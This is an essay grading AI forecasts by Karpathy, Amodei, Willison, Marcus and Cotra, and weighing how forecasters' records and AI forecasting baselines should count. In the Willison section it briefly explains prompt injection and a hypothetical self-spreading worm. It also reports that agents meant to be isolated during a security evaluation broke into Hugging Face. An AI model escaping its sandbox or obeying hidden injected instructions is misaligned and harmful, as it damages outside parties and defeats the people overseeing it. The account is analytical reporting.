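Karpathy made his remark in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, while explaining why companies couldn't yet hire an agent as they would an employee or an intern. He listed several things agents lacked, including the ability to keep learning from what people told them. He argued that these problems were difficult but solvable, and he expected agents to improve throughout the decade, though many people took his timeline as a dismissal of AI.

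In October 2025 he found coding agents unhelpful for a programming project of his own. In December he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. By January 2026 he said he had rapidly switched from writing most of his code by hand to leaving about 80% of it to agents.

Karpathy's later statements don't refute his October forecast, because the forecast was about agents that could do an employee's whole job and the later statements were about writing code. They do suggest he was too pessimistic about the near future of coding. The forecast probably won't be settled for years, unless agents can do an employee's whole job sooner than he predicted.

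#### Amodei's six to twelve months

Amodei made this claim at the World Economic Forum in Davos, ten months after he predicted that AI would soon write 90% of code. The Davos claim is much stronger because it covers everything a software engineer does from start to finish. He also hedged it more, with "might" and "maybe".

No company had shown that AI did most of this work alone when the six-month date passed in July 2026. The best available figures cover other kinds of technical work or only parts of the job. In October, for example, OpenAI's agents still couldn't do most jobs on their own when the work involved the software that runs finished models. That would be surprising if AI were already doing most of an engineer's work.

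The forecast's twelve months end in January 2027, so it is too early to mark it false. A fair test would be to take a random sample of the tasks that engineers at a leading AI company finished that month and count how many an agent completed with no human contribution after the initial request. "Most" would mean more than half. Only the companies have the records needed for this test.

#### OpenAI's research intern

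When OpenAI announced its goal, it was unusually frank that it might fail completely, so it should gain or lose little credit as a forecaster whether or not it meets the goal.

The verdict depends on how "intern" is defined. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI defined its intern as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Human direction is reasonable to allow, since real interns need it too, but the definition covers both a system that needs a little advice and one that a researcher has to rescue every hour.

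Some of OpenAI's other figures suggest that the agents had considerable help. A month after the announcement, its agents could complete fewer than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks alone, and a task of a few days is several times as long. So the claim is plausible for agents with a supervisor but probably false for agents working alone. An outside group could check it by giving the same tasks to an agent and to interns, and allowing both the same amount of help from a supervisor.

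### Two sceptics and two meanings of "agent"

Simon Willison, a programmer with a widely read blog about language models, and Gary Marcus both doubted at the start of 2025 that AI agents would succeed that year. In January 2026, Willison wrote of his predictions, "With hindsight I did very badly" (Willison 2026, *Oxide and Friends Predictions 2026, today at 4pm PT*). Marcus, however, counted 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions as correct and wrote that, despite the hype, agents had not proved reliable.

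Willison's forecast had the headline "Agents fail to happen, again", but he specifically meant assistants that could act partly on their own for their owners, for example by booking flights. He thought language models were too unreliable for this and, more importantly, too gullible. An assistant with a credit card might buy from the first website that claimed to have the best bargains.

In the same post, Willison made exceptions for agents that write, run and correct code, and for agents that search for information and write it up, because both had already been shown to work. These were the two kinds of agent that succeeded in 2025. As worded, his forecast was largely correct.

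He judged himself harshly when he called the prediction "half right" on 31 December, because he was in effect comparing the headline he wrote in January with a broader definition of agents that he had adopted by September. Under that definition, an agent is a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. The all-purpose assistant hadn't appeared, but agents in this broader sense plainly had, and they were extremely useful.

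His harsher verdict, five days after "half right", covered all his predictions from the year before. Some of the others had gone badly for a different reason: they described things that had already happened, as a few minutes of searching would have shown. He had predicted that a film made with generative AI tools would win an Oscar within six years, then learned that *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, which had already won seven, had used some. He had also predicted that journalists would win a Pulitzer Prize with help from AI within three years, then found that two winners had disclosed using it in 2024, though probably an older kind.

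Marcus had forecast that companies would hype agents throughout 2025 but that agents would be far from reliable, except perhaps in very narrow uses. Reliability is a higher standard than usefulness, and the gap can be large. In METR's figures, GPT-5's 80% time horizon was less than a fifth of its 50% time horizon. An agent that fails half the time can still be very useful to a programmer who can check its work quickly, but it would not be reliable enough to book someone's holiday.

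| Meaning of "agent" | State of agents at the end of 2025 | Did they "fail to happen"? |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant that acts in the world and spends its owner's money | No widely trusted product | Yes |
| A system that does long tasks reliably without supervision | Short tasks only | Yes |
| A language model that uses tools in a loop to reach a goal | Widely used for coding and search | No |

Most of the difference between the two verdicts comes from the definitions. A grader who applied each man's original wording would probably mark both forecasts about agents as mostly correct. Both would do worse if the grader asked instead whether the forecast would have prepared a reader for 2025. Readers of either headline could easily have missed the year's most important development, although a careful reader of Willison's second heading would have seen it coming.

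Willison and Marcus also graded themselves differently. Willison judged himself by the impression he had given, while Marcus counted the predictions he considered to have come true. Their grades of "very badly" and "sixteen of seventeen" are therefore poor evidence of who forecasts better. On agents, Willison's forecast was more informative because it separated the uses that would work from those that wouldn't.

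### Willison's forecasts for 2026

Willison made new one-, three- and six-year forecasts on the same podcast in January 2026 and published them in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends* (2026). He discussed some of them again on the podcast in July, but the one-year forecasts aren't due until January 2027.

The first was that it would become undeniable during 2026 that language models write good code. "Undeniable" is hard to grade because some people will deny almost anything. He also predicted, more specifically, that nobody would get through the next three months still believing that all AI-written code was junk. One person who still believed it would make that prediction literally false, but it has probably come true as a claim about informed opinion. By then, developers were turning down paid work with METR because they didn't want to program without AI, which is more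 persuasive than what they say in surveys.

Willison may have been forecasting how long other people would take to notice a change that had already happened. In May, *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (Willison, 2026) dated the turning point for coding models to November 2025, two months before his forecast. He had also written in January that he typed less than a tenth of his code by hand.

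His second forecast was that 2026 would be the year "we're going to solve sandboxing". Sandboxing means running code in an isolated space where it can't steal data or damage the computer. He wanted never again to run a stranger's code outside a sandbox on any of his devices. The technology exists, and he thought it mainly needed to become easier to use. He didn't say how many people would have to use it for the problem to count as solved. With about six weeks of 2026 left, it seems unlikely that most programmers have stopped installing code without a sandbox.

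#### The disaster forecast

Willison also predicted a "Challenger disaster" for the security of coding agents. Engineers had known for years about the faulty part that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, but NASA had become used to the risk because earlier launches had succeeded. He thought programmers, including himself, were becoming used to giving agents almost unlimited access to their computers. The worst case he described was a worm that spreads by prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads. The worm would add itself to software packages and infect everyone who installed them.

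In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated the attack and published a report in August. The attack was a serious failure involving agents, and a grader could argue that it satisfied the spirit of the forecast.

The July attack didn't match the mechanism Willison described. The agents were taking part in a test of hacking ability, not working on a programmer's own computer, and no outsider had tricked them with hidden instructions. Someone who had followed his advice and restricted their own coding agent would have been no safer from this attack. The best entry is probably "Open; a related disaster happened in July".

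Willison says that he predicts a headline-grabbing prompt injection attack every six months and that it never happens. He may still be right about the danger. If the chance were 10% in each half-year, he could easily wait five years for an attack. But a forecaster who expects a rare event should give it a probability, because repeating "soon" will eventually produce a hit whatever the true risk is.

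#### The browser built with AI

Willison's three-year forecast progressed the fastest. He predicted that by January 2029 somebody would have built a full web browser mostly with AI help, and that this wouldn't be surprising. Browsers are among the most complicated programs, but public test suites check whether they follow the standards, so agents can keep working until the tests pass.

Within about two weeks of his forecast, Willison was looking at FastRender, a browser that Wilson Lin, an engineer at the company behind Cursor, had built with a system of agents. Up to about 2,000 agents worked at once, some planning the work and others doing it, and they produced more than a million lines of code in a few weeks (Willison, 2026). FastRender was slow, but it could show pages from Wikipedia and CNN well enough to use.

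FastRender fell well short of a full browser. One of the agents had switched off JavaScript, the language that makes most modern websites interactive, because support for it wasn't finished. The agents had also copied in existing software for some jobs they were supposed to do from scratch. Lin said the team had built FastRender to study how large groups of agents behave and had never meant it for real use.

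The second attempt was more surprising, because Willison had assumed that a project like this would need many agents and millions of lines of code. A programmer annoyed by the publicity around FastRender built a simpler browser in three days with a single agent and 20,000 lines. It used the operating system to draw images and text but no other outside libraries. When Willison opened his own blog in it, almost everything appeared in the right place, though one picture was missing.

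On 27 January he therefore raised the forecast, saying he now expected a small team with AI assistance to build a "production-grade" browser by 2029. The new forecast is harder to satisfy in that the browser has to be good enough for ordinary people to rely on, but easier in that the team only has to use AI assistance rather than build the browser mostly with AI.

Neither version had come true by late November 2026. The nearest candidate is probably Ladybird, an independent browser that a small team had been developing for years. Willison (2026) reported early in the year that its developers had used AI to help translate a critical library into another programming language. In June the project stopped accepting code from the public. Its leader, Andreas Kling, explained that a large contribution used to be evidence of a large effort but no longer was (quoted in Willison, 2026).

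Ladybird's first alpha, an early test version, came out in November. It isn't production-grade, and people wrote much of the browser before agents could have. If Ladybird becomes dependable by January 2029, it could satisfy the revised forecast without satisfying the original. Willison could avoid a dispute over the result by deciding now whether a project people started by hand counts, what share of the code AI has to write, and which public tests the browser has to pass.

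#### The longer forecasts

His other three-year forecast is that programmers will know by January 2029 whether AI has made them more or less valuable. Agents make code much cheaper, which could leave programmers with less work or increase demand for software so much that they have more. The second outcome would be an example of the Jevons paradox, in which people use more of something because it has become cheaper to use. Willison hopes for this outcome but didn't predict it, so he will be wrong only if the answer is still unclear in January 2029. It could well be, because interest rates and hiring fashions also affect programmers' pay.

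In his bolder six-year forecast, Willison expects that by January 2032 nobody will be paid just to type code, although software engineering will still be an enormous career. A grader can check the two halves separately, using a survey of how programmers spend their day for the first and official employment figures for the second. "Nobody" is too strict for a survey, since a few people will probably still be maintaining old systems by hand. A threshold such as fewer than 5% of professional programmers typing code for more than an hour a day would be measurable and keep most of his meaning.

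## How much weight a forecaster's record deserves

Nobody can grade Willison's six-year forecast until 2032, and many AI forecasts have later dates. Anyone who has to judge such a forecast sooner can only look at the forecaster's record on other questions. That record counts for more if the questions resembled the new one in subject and time span, if their outcomes had separate causes, and if the forecaster was more accurate than a simple rule. It also matters who chose which forecasts to grade.

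Cotra's record shows how much a forecast's time span can matter. She came third of 421 people in the AI Digest survey for 2025, according to Epoch AI. But her 2020 report centred its forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) on the 2050s. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander considers that date no longer plausible.

### Accuracy over months and over decades

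Superforecasters keep some of their advantage when they forecast further ahead. Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, in which superforecasters could tell events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. But 300 days is less than a year, and in a November 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander mentions only one study of forecasts over 25 years and leaves open whether its results apply more widely.

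The AI Digest survey provides a rough test of whether accuracy over one year is a good guide to accuracy over twenty in AI forecasting. Its respondents were about evenly split over whether machines would outdo people at every task by 2030 or only later. If one-year accuracy were a good guide, one group might have done clearly better on the year's benchmark questions. The group with early dates had a mean score of −0.014 and the group with later dates had +0.059, on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2, where higher is better. A gap this small could easily be chance (p = 0.39).

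A reader therefore can't use these results to choose between the two groups' dates. People who agree about next year's benchmarks can also disagree about the next twenty years. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who argues that AGI is decades away. He and Lifland disagree largely about how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards AGI, so even a perfect record of predicting benchmark scores wouldn't show which of them is right.

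### Biological Anchors

Cotra's 2020 report, known as Biological Anchors, estimated how much computation it would take to train an AGI and when developers would have that much. For the first part, she combined several guesses based on biology. One started from the computing power of a human brain, and another from the computation performed by all animals over the course of evolution. For the second part, she projected "effective compute", which is the computation developers can afford multiplied by the efficiency of their algorithms. If effective compute has to grow by a factor R and grows g-fold each year, the wait is

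years = log(R) / log(g)

The answer depends heavily on g, the yearly growth factor for effective compute. Suppose an AGI needed 10 billion times the effective compute of GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020. Reaching that level would take about 25 years if effective compute grew 2.5-fold a year, but just over nine if it grew 12-fold.

Those two rates come from *Takeoff speeds update*, a 2025 forum post about a later model that Tom Davidson built on Cotra's work. Davidson's model had assumed growth of about 2.5-fold a year, while Epoch AI's data implied about 12-fold.

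Much of Cotra's report has held up well. Alexander credits Cotra with foreseeing that AI would improve mainly through more computation, and with roughly predicting the fall in the price of computing and the growth in companies' spending on it. He attributes most of the report's error to its assumption about how fast algorithms become more efficient. Cotra assumed about 30% a year, but later estimates for leading AI systems are about 200%.

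| Source of the rate | Efficiency after 1 year | Efficiency after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption | 1.3 times | 14 times |
| The 2020 study she started from | 1.7 times | 180 times |
| Later estimate for leading AI systems | 3 times | 59,000 times |

After one year, Cotra's assumption is too low by a factor of 2.3, which might hardly affect a forecast of next year's benchmark scores. After ten years, the error compounds to a factor of more than 4,000. Such compounding is probably the main reason someone who forecasts AI well one year ahead can do badly thirty years ahead.

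The study in the second row, by Hernandez and Brown, measured progress on an image-recognition task. Alexander says later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones, and this task was easy. Cotra then lowered the study's rate further because she thought researchers could improve faster on a narrow, well-defined test than on general ability. On a logarithmic scale, her adjustment accounts for about 30% of the total error, and the study's own rate accounts for the rest. She wrote in the report that she had done "very little research" on this input, so a careful reader in 2020 could have given the final date less weight.

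#### Other explanations for the late date

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, blames the method instead. A chain of rough guesses can work when each is off by about a factor of two, because the errors partly cancel, but it fails if one of the quantities is irrelevant to the answer. The reply points out that nematode worms account for over 90% of the computation in the evolution estimate, and questions whether their nervous systems reveal anything about how hard AGI is to build. Alexander answers that the highest and lowest estimates cancel out, so removing them hardly changes the predicted date. That doesn't defend the method, since one that produces an irrelevant number may produce others that are harder to notice.

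The reply also says that Cotra missed a change in how AI improves. Since 2024, companies have gained a lot by letting models use more computation on each answer, not only in training. A commenter partly defended her, because answers that use ever more computation soon cost more than hiring a person.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure had largely determined Cotra's forecast date in advance. If she had used the correct rate of algorithmic progress, the commenter argued, she might have adjusted some other input until the result sounded reasonable. The commenter didn't accuse her of dishonesty and wasn't sure which explanation was right.

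If one wrong number caused the error, correcting it should give the next model a better date. *Takeoff speeds update* revised Davidson's model this way, which moved its date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to about 2030. Faster growth in effective compute alone moved it only to late 2034. The rest of the change came from an estimate that AI in 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which the writer admits is hard to ground in evidence. If social pressure caused the error, the new date is just as suspect, because by 2025 many people in the field expected AGI around 2030.

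The post also made shorter-term predictions, including that revenue at the leading AI companies would grow by a factor of 3 to 10 during 2025. It grew by a factor of about 4.8, according to Epoch AI. This counts in the writer's favour, but it tests a belief about sales, not the much more doubtful estimate of how much research AI can automate.

It is too early to conclude, as the LessWrong reply does, that Cotra was wrong and that Yudkowsky, who had attacked her method, was right. Her date looks late compared with other people's current forecasts and with her own revised one (she had moved to 2040 by 2022), but nobody had built an AGI by late November 2026. So far, only her forecasts of the inputs, such as spending and efficiency, can be checked against outcomes.

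### When only some forecasts have come due

Forecasts of AGI go back to the 1950s, so there should be a long record to learn from. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) drew on a collection of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint of any range.

The predictions often differed by fifty years. About a third placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction. One common explanation is that such a date is near enough to make the predictor's work seem important, but too far off to embarrass them during their career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying of old age, but only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

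Armstrong and Sotala had reason to expect poor predictions. Research on expertise finds that experts do best on repetitive tasks with quick feedback, but someone predicting AGI usually does so only a few times and never learns the answer. The two researchers recommended breaking the problem into parts and predicting earlier steps, which people can check.

Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted result was that experts' predictions looked like everyone else's. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explained that this result came from a spreadsheet error, and both of them agreed. The column they had read as "expert" or "non-expert" apparently recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority instead of on a model or an argument. As a result, Brooks, Kurzweil and three others appeared in both groups.

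Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who made them. The share that placed AI 10 to 25 years away was 54% for researchers working on AGI, 27% for other AI researchers, 47% for futurists and 13% for everyone else. The samples are small, but they suggest that the groups differed. They don't show which group was more accurate.

Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like the rest. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody had built human-level AI by 2012, so every prediction with an earlier date had failed, however well reasoned and whoever made it. If ten people in 2000 had each predicted a different date for AGI, at five-year intervals from 2005 to 2050, and it arrived in 2027, the middle of their range would be almost exactly right. But a grader in 2012 could mark only the first two predictions, and would conclude that people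 expect AI too soon.

Selection can also make forecasters look too cautious. The question "Will AI do this by 2030?" can resolve Yes in 2026, but it can't resolve No until the end of 2030. If someone grades all the questions that have resolved so far, the sample will contain too many events that happened quickly. It is safer to grade only questions whose deadlines have passed, including those that resolved early.

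Other kinds of selection happen before anyone grades the predictions. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* suggests that people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to become AI experts, and that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. AI Impacts still guessed that predictions about AI could be fairly informative, though less reliable than many other kinds.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND drafted mostly by language models and checked by researchers, concludes that the field still lacks the resolved forecasts needed to measure calibration. Forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of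 labour was 2116.

Sarma and colleagues think the signal is stronger because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing have all moved towards earlier dates. This agreement is some evidence, but the unexpected success of language models since 2022 probably shifted all of these forecasts, so they may agree because they reflect the same event.

The review recommends that officials who have to plan anyway name in advance the events that would make them reconsider. One example is AI that can complete software projects that take several weeks on its own. The week-long tasks in METR's November update fall short of that, so the event hadn't clearly happened by late November 2026. Officials can watch for it without deciding whose date for AGI to believe.

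### Experts and superforecasters on AI

Forecasts over shorter periods can be compared with results, and forecasters have often underestimated AI progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, organised a contest in which skilled forecasters predicted scores on several AI benchmarks. They expected the best score on MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, to reach 12.7% by the following summer, but it reached 50.3%.

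The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament between June and October 2022, with 169 superforecasters and experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-range questions had resolved. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. That overall result doesn't show how they differed on AI. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* explains that both groups underestimated progress on MATH and on two tests of general knowledge and reading, the superforecasters more than the experts.

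According to Longterm Wiki, whose summary of the tournament is partly machine-written, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the AI outcomes that occurred, and experts gave 24.6%, about two and a half times as much. If that ratio held on three benchmarks with independent outcomes, the evidence would favour the experts' view of AI by about 16 to 1 (2.5 × 2.5 × 2.5). But better language models raised all three scores. If the three therefore count as one case, the evidence favours the experts by only 2.5 to 1. The true figure is probably much closer to 2.5 to 1 than to 16 to 1.

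The institute's 2026 panel seems to show the same tendency, since its median forecasts for time horizons and hard programming-contest problems were both too low. But these are only two coding measures from a year of rapid progress in coding, and most of the panel's longer-range forecasts haven't come due. The AI Digest respondents, who mostly expected AGI early, made the opposite error and were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified.

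Alexander reports two explanations from people who study forecasting. One is that forecasters made one large error about AI between 2022 and 2026, which affected many questions at once and may not recur. The other is that their usual method works poorly for AI. Superforecasters tend to start from how often similar things happened in the past and adjust a little. In AI, people who trusted one big idea, that more computation reliably produces better models, have often done better. This would be an exception to Tetlock's finding that "foxes" forecast better than "hedgehogs".

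A slowdown in AI progress would help separate these explanations, but more questions about the same models won't help much. If superforecasters notice the slowdown first, their caution will look like skill again. If they keep underestimating progress even after several surprises, their method is probably at fault. Until then, it seems reasonable to adjust their one-year AI forecasts somewhat towards faster progress, but not to apply the same correction to a forecast date in the 2040s.

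### When one organisation supplies most of the evidence

Forecasters can also share a source of data. In August, Costa (2026, *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*) checked whether the public record of AI progress is good enough to support dated forecasts. He had set out to build his own forecast but found he couldn't without strong extra assumptions.

His sample contained 62 AI systems. Public estimates of training computation were available for 43 of them and METR time horizons for 26, but only seven had both. Companies that keep their models private rarely disclose training computation, and METR had measured none of the sample's 35 openly available models. Anyone who wants to forecast time horizons from computing power, much as Cotra forecast AGI, therefore has only seven models to use, all from a narrow stretch of AI's history.

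Of the 71 measurements Costa counted, 52 came from METR's time-horizon work. By a standard index of concentration, the measurements are as concentrated as if they came from fewer than two equally used sources. Five correct forecasts of METR's time horizons are therefore weaker evidence of skill than five correct forecasts of results from separate laboratories.

Changes in METR's tasks may also affect the measured doubling time. Costa compared seven models that METR had measured on both its old and enlarged task collections. He found that if one model's horizon was twice another's on the old tasks, it was about 2.3 times as long on the new ones. Taken at face value, this would shorten a doubling time of four months to about 3.3 months with no change in the models. The uncertainty is large, since the 95% interval for the 2.3 figure runs from about 2, which would mean almost no stretching, to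 2.6. Costa estimates that reliably detecting even a 10% departure would take about 31 models measured on both collections.

Costa chose his sample by hand and left out some systems he knew about, and nobody has yet peer-reviewed the paper. AI companies also have much more data than the public does. But his count of seven is easy to check, and it supports his main recommendation that forecasters should state which version of a test they mean, how the model was run and how many independent sources they used. A grader can then tell whether a good record came from understanding AI or from following one chart.

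### AI systems as a baseline

A baseline can be an AI forecaster as well as a simple trend. On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from FutureSearch's AI takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars.

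This makes it practical to give almost any forecast a baseline. On the day someone publishes a forecast, a grader can ask an AI forecaster the same question, save the answer with its date, and score both when the question resolves. Markets can't provide a baseline for most questions, because nobody has opened a market on them. The grader shouldn't show the AI the person's forecast, and should turn off its web search if the forecast is already online. Otherwise the AI may just repeat the person's forecast.

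AI forecasters are known to copy market prices. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than the prices they had been given, and none did better once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons. An AI that copies a market can still serve as a baseline, but its forecasts aren't independent of the market's.

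The cup is limited evidence of skill. Entrants earned the most points by staying close to the truth for the longest time, which suits a program that can answer every question at once and update its answers daily. The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches.

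Ranks can also mislead. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring cup, in the top 3%. It also came 33rd among the 54 entrants who had answered most of the questions, which put it in the bottom half of that group.

Trading profits are also a poor measure of forecasting skill if the trader is singled out after winning. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, the sixth-best return in the market's history. With enough traders, a few will make very large profits by luck, and newspapers seldom write about the ones who lose. Preseen itself didn't finish in the cup's top five.

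The cup's questions all resolved within about four months. Good Judgment notes that even on ForecastBench, only a fraction of the questions had resolved, mostly those with the shortest deadlines. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks people still forecast better than AI over periods of years, but capable AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check.

According to Alexander, AI forecasters have also underestimated AI, and instructions don't easily correct this. Researchers told him that a system instructed to assume fast progress raises all its numbers without working out what else would change. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, the systems also did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as what would happen if a government adopted some policy. An AI baseline is therefore most useful for predicting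 things like next spring's benchmark scores, and least useful for predicting the date of AGI.

Alexander describes an experiment that could test long-range forecasts without waiting decades. Researchers would build models trained without any information about recent events, then have them predict those events. By comparing one-year and twenty-year forecasts on thousands of questions, they could see whether the models that did best at one year also did best at twenty. Removing every trace of later information would be hard, and a single stray document could give a model the answer it was supposed to predict.
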